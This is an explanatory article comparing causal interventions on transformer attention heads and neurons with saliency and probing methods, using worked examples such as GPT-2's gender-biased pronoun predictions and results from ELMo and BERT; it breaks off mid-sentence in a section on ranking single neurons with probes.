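# Causal interventions on attention heads and neurons, compared with probing and saliency methods

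## Heads, neurons and three ways of explaining a model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A network's designers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) on which its behaviour depends, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning. Researchers have mostly tried to explain language models, the networks that predict the next word of a text, in three ways. Saliency methods, also called input attribution, score each part of the input by its importance to one prediction. Probing trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Intervention changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the output.

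In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate claims from causal analysis of a model's internals as the strongest available, but grant that such analysis is resource-intensive and often incomplete. Much of this work concerns two parts of a transformer, the attention head and the neuron. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use the word "component" mainly for these two, meaning a single part of the network that a researcher can change by itself. Researchers dispute whether changing components explains more than saliency or probing does, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what a head and a neuron compute.

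### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models use the transformer architecture, as did GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used the prompt "The nurse said that" to study gender bias in GPT-2. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In the paper's worked example, it gave "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%.

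The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has four, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every component reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues developed this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They put the length of each vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

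The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) searches these heads for the ones that introduce gender bias into the prediction.

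An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it, the rest of the computation is:

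$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and $a_{ij}$ is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The constant $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head mixes the values in proportion to the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the mixture back into a vector of the stream's dimension. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

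In the example, a head whose query at "that" matches its key at "nurse" will move information from the "nurse" position to the "that" position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which information the head reads and how it writes it. A head with a large attention weight on "nurse" may therefore be moving information about gender, information about hospitals, or almost nothing.

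The MLP works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and each has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$ and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$. The neuron multiplies its input vector with the stream and passes the result through a simple non-linear function $g$ (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero). This gives a single number per token, the neuron's activation $n_u$. The MLP adds to the stream the sum over all its neurons:

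$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(x_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

A neuron's output vector is fixed, and the prompt changes only how much of it is added. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that the input vector detects a pattern in the preceding text and the output vector favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

Papers define "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for the values that come out of the non-linear function. Their reason is that one could rotate the coordinates of a purely linear layer and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the model's output, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. With a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such a rotation would generally change the output. Vig and colleagues, like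 Mueller and colleagues, also call a single coordinate of a layer's output a neuron, and this difference matters when comparing results.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector at the final position, here "that", by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This is the only position with access to the whole prompt. The result is one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the figures above imply that the logit for "she" is about 2.0 higher than the logit for "he" in the nurse sentence and about 2.6 lower in the man sentence. Experimenters often report a logit difference like this, usually the logit for a right answer minus the logit for a wrong one.

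The word at the last position, "that", has no gender, and MLPs cannot move information between positions. Any information about "nurse" that the model uses to predict the pronoun must therefore have reached the last position through attention heads. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* uses this argument to justify focusing on heads.

### Changing one part while the rest runs on

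Every head and every neuron acts on the stream by addition, so the final logits split into a sum with one term per component:

$$\text{logits} = x^{0} W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}\, W_U + \sum_{\text{neurons}} n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u W_U$$

Here $x^{0}$ is the last token's starting vector, and all terms refer to the last position. A researcher can measure how much each component contributes directly to "she" or "he", and can delete or replace any term. Standard descriptions of the transformer obscure this sum because they concatenate the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting the matrix into one block per head and summing the results gives exactly the same answer, and they call the heads "independent and additive". If a researcher overwrites one head, the other heads in its layer still compute exactly what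 they did before.

Components in later layers do not, since they read a stream that has changed. Ferrando and colleagues work through a toy case with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, in which a single matrix stands for each head ($W_1$ and $W_2$):

$$\text{logits} = xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

Deleting the first head removes both its direct contribution to the output and the contribution relayed through the second head, so the output changes by the sum of the two. In a real model, the deletion may also change where later heads attend and which later neurons are active, so the relayed part need not be a simple product of matrices.

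The sum also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on everything in the stream. The split into terms is exact only if one holds that scale fixed. Newer models differ in other details. In Llama 3, for instance, groups of heads share keys and values, and a neuron's activation is the product of two factors. But each head still adds a vector to the stream, and each neuron's activation still multiplies a fixed vector.

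### Three questions, and a barometer

One way to explain the pronoun is to find which words of the prompt mattered to it. A saliency method gives each of the four tokens a score, and "nurse" would probably score high. A second way is to find what information is present at a given point inside the model. A probe might show, for example, that the stream at "that" is enough to tell sentences about nurses from sentences about doctors. That information would then be decodable there, whether or not the model uses it. A third way is to find what a given part does. A researcher could run the nurse sentence, replace one head's output with that head's output from the man sentence, and measure how far the logits move from "she" towards "he".

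The case for the last procedure rests on the difference between observing and intervening. A barometer falls before a storm, so a person who only watches the dial can forecast storms fairly well. But the dial does not cause storms, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. To find this out, one has to move the needle by hand and see whether the weather changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to show that how the needle is set also matters. If an experimenter first checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match, the needle and the storm will still agree. The setting has to come from something unrelated to the pressure, such as a randomising device, and it must affect the weather, if at all, only through the needle. Philosophers call such a change "surgical".

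Activations can predict a behavior without causing it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chat model whose activations at one layer accurately predict when it will refuse a request. That layer might produce the refusals, or an earlier layer might represent a different concept that influences both the activations and the refusals. Overwriting the activations can distinguish between these possibilities. If refusals then change, the experiment shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that it doesn't show that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will carry over to new attempts to trick the model. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on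 the next rung up. The lowest rung is association, the second is intervention, and the third concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to this sort of experiment. A doctor can never observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise for a language model, since one can run the same sentence with and without a change to a single head. Each result applies only to the sentence tested, so a general claim requires many sentences or a theory of the mechanism.

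Some saliency methods also intervene, but on the input instead of on a component. They delete a word and record how the prediction changes. This can show that "nurse" matters to the prediction, but not which components connect "nurse" to "she".

### What "mechanistic" and "causal" cover

Much of the literature on heads and neurons is called mechanistic interpretability, but the term doesn't reliably indicate which methods a study uses. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which dominated computer vision at the time but were losing credibility. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues, writing at Anthropic in 2021, defined the aim as reverse engineering, comparable to recovering readable source code from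 a compiled program. Their definition doesn't require experiments. Saphra and Wiegreffe find the term now used in four senses: research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a model, any research that describes a model's internals, the work of one community with roots in AI safety, and the whole field of interpretability.

"Causal" is the narrower word for a method, since it implies that somebody changed something and measured the effect. Mueller and colleagues describe the overlap between causal and mechanistic work as "significant, but not total". Sparse autoencoders, among the best-known mechanistic tools, are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large set. They learn from recorded activations alone, so their features are correlational until someone intervenes on them. Conversely, Vig and colleagues measured the causal effects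 of single heads and neurons in 2020 as part of ordinary research on language processing, without the mechanistic label. A popular guide later credited activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another, to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to Vig's group and one other in 2020.

Some recent definitions of mechanistic interpretability return to an emphasis on causation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues require both work on a model's internals and causal claims backed by interventions, so a probe qualifies only if someone then tests its findings by intervening. They still discuss sparse autoencoders at length, on the grounds that descriptive methods often identify what to intervene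 on.

Defenders of saliency hold that knowing which inputs a prediction depended on is enough for many purposes, such as debugging. Researchers who probe want to know what a model represents, and consider that a finding in itself. Those who intervene on heads and neurons reply that neither kind of result shows what the model does with its inputs or representations. Other critics also want causal evidence but doubt that the usual experiments provide it. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that activation patching needs, including that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate dormant circuits. Pragmatists would judge any method by its usefulness in practice. Much of this disagreement depends on questions that experiments can address. Do models use the information that probes decode? Do saliency scores and attention weights predict what an intervention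 will do? Can anyone isolate the effect of one component when later ones respond to the change? Are heads and neurons the right units, given that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things? The disagreement also concerns whether an explanation is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence can distinguish it from its rivals, and which methods work better in practice for editing a model, steering it or detecting what it is doing.

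## The case for saliency and attention maps

Saliency methods are meant for a user who wants to know why a particular input led to a particular output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) frames this as asking which features mattered, and by how much. The user might be a doctor who wants to see which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis, an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), the user is more often the model's developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful (to match what the model computes) and cares less whether it looks plausible. In both cases the explanation should be in terms of the input, because the user can read and change it.

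A saliency map is a list of scores, one per pixel or token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that infinitely many lists would fit, because there are many unknown scores and only one prediction. Saliency methods differ in how they choose a list.

### From slopes to contributions

In a linear model, the weight on each input shows how strongly that input affects the output. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to explain image classifiers. For an image $I_0$ and a class score $S_c$, they computed the gradient

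$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, finds all these slopes in one backward pass. A large slope marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues combined their saliency maps with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only to name objects. The maps evidently contain information about where the object is. This doesn't show which pixels the classifier relied on, because a classifier may also rely on the background.

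In a language model each token enters as a vector, so its gradient is a vector too, and one can take the length of that vector as the score. But a slope is not yet a contribution. If a linear model has a weight of 3 on some input and that input is 0, the slope is 3 and the input adds nothing to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for this:

$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

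Bastings and Filippova call the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency.

Both fail where the function is flat. Take a network with one input, where ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises with a slope of 1 until $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is $0 \times 2 = 0$. This attributes none of the output to the only input, although moving that input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

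Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem with integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

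In the example, $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, so the points on the line are $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 after that. The integral is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and multiplying by $2 - 0$ gives a score of 1, which is the whole change. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

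### Axioms in place of a test

Why prefer this list of scores to another? One could delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the prediction collapses, but it might collapse only because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of any experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. They therefore wrote down properties that a good method should have:

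- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature on which the function doesn't depend gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, whatever their internal structure.
- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
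- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both input and baseline, get equal scores.

The plain gradient breaks the first of these, as the example shows. Integrated gradients satisfies all five, and it is the only method that adds up gradients along a single path and always respects symmetry. These results are theorems, so they hold for any model that meets their assumptions. Wang and colleagues caution that scores can satisfy such axioms and still be useless as explanations.

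Completeness also lets users check the arithmetic by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in output. For the nurse sentence, let the output be the logit for "she" minus the logit for "he", and let the baseline be the same sentence with "man" in place of "nurse". The output rises from about −2.6 for the baseline to about 2.0 for the nurse sentence. The other three tokens are identical in the two sentences, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for each of them, and so are their scores. "Nurse" therefore gets all 4.6, the same change one would measure by swapping the word. With a baseline of zeros, the other tokens could also get nonzero scores.

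The choice of baseline thus changes what an attribution measures. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, each input gets an attribution of one half. From $(1, 0)$, the second input gets all of the attribution, because only the second input has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a published score means little unless the baseline is reported with it.

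The scores have exposed real faults. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They also found that the name "charles" counted towards "yes or no" in a model that classifies questions by the type of answer needed. A developer can act on either finding without knowing what any single neuron does.

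### Sharing out the credit

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that do the same job. Suppose a review contains "dreadful" and "boring", and either is enough for a model to class it as negative. Deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this. One adds the $n$ features in every possible order and averages the change in output at the moment feature $i$ arrives:

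$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the review, whichever word is added first accounts for the whole change in output, so each gets half the credit. The nurse prompt has four tokens and 16 subsets, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional token, so longer prompts require approximations.

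In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The sum must match the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features. The theorem doesn't specify what it means for a word to be absent. Researchers can delete the word, replace it with an average, or fill the gap with likely alternatives, and these choices may produce different scores.

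Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

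### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score, its "relevance", and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. For a linear layer the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_j$ the total that $j$ receives. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4, and the receiving unit has a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. Apart from what bias terms absorb, each layer's relevances add up to the same total.

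Transformers complicate this because their attention weights and the scale applied by layer normalisation both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats both as constants, so each head becomes a linear layer. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, so some of it also reaches the queries and keys.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested these rules on 29,000 examples of subject-verb agreement. It used them to score each token's contribution to the logit difference between the singular and the plural verb, then checked whether at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for which this was true.

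| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

Accuracy varies greatly between saliency methods. On Llama, the plain gradient barely beats chance, while AttnLRP identifies the subject nearly nine times in ten. Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain why the rankings differ between model families. Their test also assumes that a model relies on the grammatical subject, so it would penalise a method that correctly showed the model relying on another word.

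Relevance propagation lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that subtract 1 at different points but always produce the same output, and its propagation rules gave their inputs different scores. Researchers still use the method. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP to long prompts for language models that design algorithms, to find which parts of the prompt contribute. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies relevance propagation to models trained on single-cell data, after comparing it with integrated gradients and other alternatives.

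### Attention maps

A plot of a head's attention weights seems to show how much each word mattered, with no further calculation. Early translation models encouraged this reading, because a word in the output often attended to the word it translated. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a definite meaning: how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another.

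"What Does BERT Look At?" examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, with no explicit training on grammar. Its heads can attend to words in both directions. The paper treated each head as a classifier whose answer was the word that received the most attention. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% accuracy for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another head linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for always choosing the next word. A third found an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 65% of cases, close to the 69% of a rule-based system. However, no single head captured syntax as a whole, and the best got only 34.5% of all relations right, against 26.3% for a trivial rule.

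Clark and colleagues also found that a large attention weight need not mean a large effect on the output. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to a token that only separates passages of text. The gradient of the training loss with respect to these attention weights was very small, so attending slightly more or less to the separator would hardly have changed the output. They suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply.

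Bastings and Filippova conclude that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods rather than attention weights. Attention weights describe one step of the computation, and by then the vector at a word's position may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods typically account for the whole path from input to output.

### A small "what if"

Anyone with access to the model can run a saliency method on a single prediction without labelled examples, even if the prediction is a one-off error for which no dataset exists. Gradient saliency and relevance propagation each take one backward pass, and integrated gradients usually takes a few hundred at most. A sceptic can also check by proof whether a method satisfies its axioms.

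Critics reply that such scores are only correlational. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make this criticism of attention maps, and it seems fair there, since a map records what happened in one run and its match with grammar is a pattern across sentences. The criticism fits gradients less well, because a gradient measures how much the output would change if one number in the input changed slightly and the others did not. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) says that integrated gradients, unlike probing, have "an unambiguous causal interpretation". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that, with a suitable baseline, integrated gradients can reproduce the effect of activation patching, although computing the integral is an inefficient way to do it.

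Sarpong and Commey nevertheless count all gradient methods as associational unless one makes assumptions about how the data arose. The two sides seem to have different interventions in mind. Raising a loan applicant's actual income would probably change their savings too, so predicting the result requires knowing how the two are related. A gradient describes the effect of raising only the income figure that the model receives, which can be predicted without that knowledge.

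The more serious limitation is that saliency scores do not show how the model computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network", and this follows from their method's implementation invariance. Under this axiom, two networks that compute the same function get identical scores, even if one uses a single head and the other uses fifty neurons, so the scores cannot be used to tell them apart. A score of 4.6 for "nurse" is compatible with any route through the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider it insufficient on its own to explain the internal computation.

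Saliency methods can score a model's internal components instead of input words by stopping the backward pass early. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses relevance propagation to rank attention heads, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of intervening on a component. These scores narrow down which components affect the output, but they don't show which information a head moves.

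## The case for probing

Researchers use probes to test whether a model's activations contain a property, such as the gender that people associate with a job, and at which layers, before asking how the model uses it. A component can't use information that is absent from the vectors it reads, so the results narrow the search for a mechanism. Sometimes it is enough to know that the information is present. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a speech model that stores the speaker's identity, which is a privacy risk even if the model never uses it.

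### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small distinguishes stereotypically female occupations from male ones. The researcher writes several hundred sentences like "The nurse said that", labels each occupation, runs the model on every sentence, and records the 768 numbers of the residual stream at "that" after one layer, say the sixth. The model's own weights stay fixed. The recorded vectors $h$ and their labels then serve as training data for the probe, which is usually linear:

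$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

$W$ has one row of weights per label, and $b$ has one constant per label. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences kept out of training, preferably with occupations that did not appear in training, since otherwise the probe could memorise a label for each occupation. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by depth.

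Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without affecting it. They applied probes to each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and tried to predict the category of the image. The probes were wrong 99% of the time on raw pixels, 94% after the first of 16 blocks, and 31% after the last, with the error falling at every block but one.

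A layer can only transform the information it receives and cannot add any about the image. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers instead make the information easier to use, which is what a linear probe measures. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of hexadecimal digits. Both contain the same information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

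Linear probes are also useful for studying transformers because attention heads and neurons, like the probes, begin by multiplying the residual stream by learned weights. Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, a head or neuron in the next layer could therefore directly pick up a property that a linear probe can read.

### Thermometers and craftspeople

A probe has to be trained, and its accuracy depends partly on how well it learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. If a probe can identify each word from the model's activations, it may just learn from the training labels that "the" is a determiner and "nurse" a noun. High accuracy would then be little evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

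To measure this, Hewitt and Liang built control tasks. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. "Nurse" might always count as an adverb. No linguistic knowledge helps with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

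"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, with 45 part-of-speech tags and about 40,000 training sentences. On the first layer that takes context into account, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from its own capacity. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

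The larger probe also made different mistakes, often labelling "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the dataset counts it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself created this distinction by combining two separate signals, the final "s" and the word's status as a name. But simple probes can also miss information. On the task of finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0%, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3%.

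Selectivity depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) point out in *Probing via Prompting* that a probe can memorise random labels only if the activations let it tell words apart. When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the accuracy of the same kind of linear probe on the control task fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. Instead of using a separate classifier, they train a short series of vectors to place before the input and read the answer from GPT-2's own prediction of the next token. This method identified parts of speech with 94.3% accuracy, against 89.6% for a linear probe, but they acknowledge that the trained vectors may also learn some of the task.

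### Measuring the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to search for a probe of the right size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid the search by measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a list of activations with their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is one bit when $p$ is one half, and less than 0.02 bits when $p$ is 0.99. Since Bob does not have the probe at first, Alice must also pay to send it. The description length is the total:

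$$L = L(\text{probe}) + \sum_i -\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

If a simple rule maps the activations to the labels, a probe can encode that rule in far fewer bits than a table of memorised labels would take.

Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. The online code avoids sending the probe by having both sides train it on the same labels. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to encode the next batch, then both sides train again on all the labels sent so far. This code is short if the probe learns from few examples. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the variational results for ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains the word vectors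 before any context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Description length, real tags (kilobits) | Description length, control task (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1 the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0 accuracy is misleading, because the probe does better on the random tags. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational method also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1 it kept 90 of the 2,000 units for the real tags and 532 for the random tags.

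The two remedies can still give different results for which layer represents a property best. Layer 1 has the better (shorter) description length, at 85 kilobits against 103 for layer 2. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, both in this table and in Hewitt and Liang's results for a linear probe, where it rose from 26.0 at layer 1 to 31.4 at layer 2 while accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1 and helps the probe to guess the tag. Description length doesn't penalise this, since a word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech. Researchers who claim that one layer represents parts of speech better than another therefore need to say which measure they used.

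### The argument for the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. If probing is about how much information the activations $R$ contain about a label $T$, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information. This is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activations, $H(T)$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, $H(T \mid R)$. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but any probe $q$ gives an upper limit for it, namely the average number of bits $H_q(T \mid R)$ that the probe needs per label:

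$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe's errors can only make its estimate of the information in a representation too low, so the best probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. Deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues call the question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task a "false dichotomy", because the two do not differ in terms of information.

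Two different sentences will practically never give BERT identical activations, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself, and measuring the amount of information cannot show what the model has contributed. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from their own argument that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded, and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

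They also estimated how much BERT's activations add to word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. They take the first result to mean that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test, because most words are hardly ambiguous.

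The argument is sound for the quantity it defines, but people who probe a layer rarely want to know that quantity. The next head or neuron cannot immediately use information that only a large additional network could extract, so a probe meant to show what those components could read has to be limited. Description length is one way to define ease of extraction, though it measures ease for the probe, which may differ from ease for the model.

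### From layers to single neurons

A linear probe has a weight for every neuron, and Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used these weights to rank neurons. They studied a translation system and a language model, both of them recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. By "neuron" they meant any single coordinate of a hidden vector. They trained the probe's weights $\theta$ by minimising

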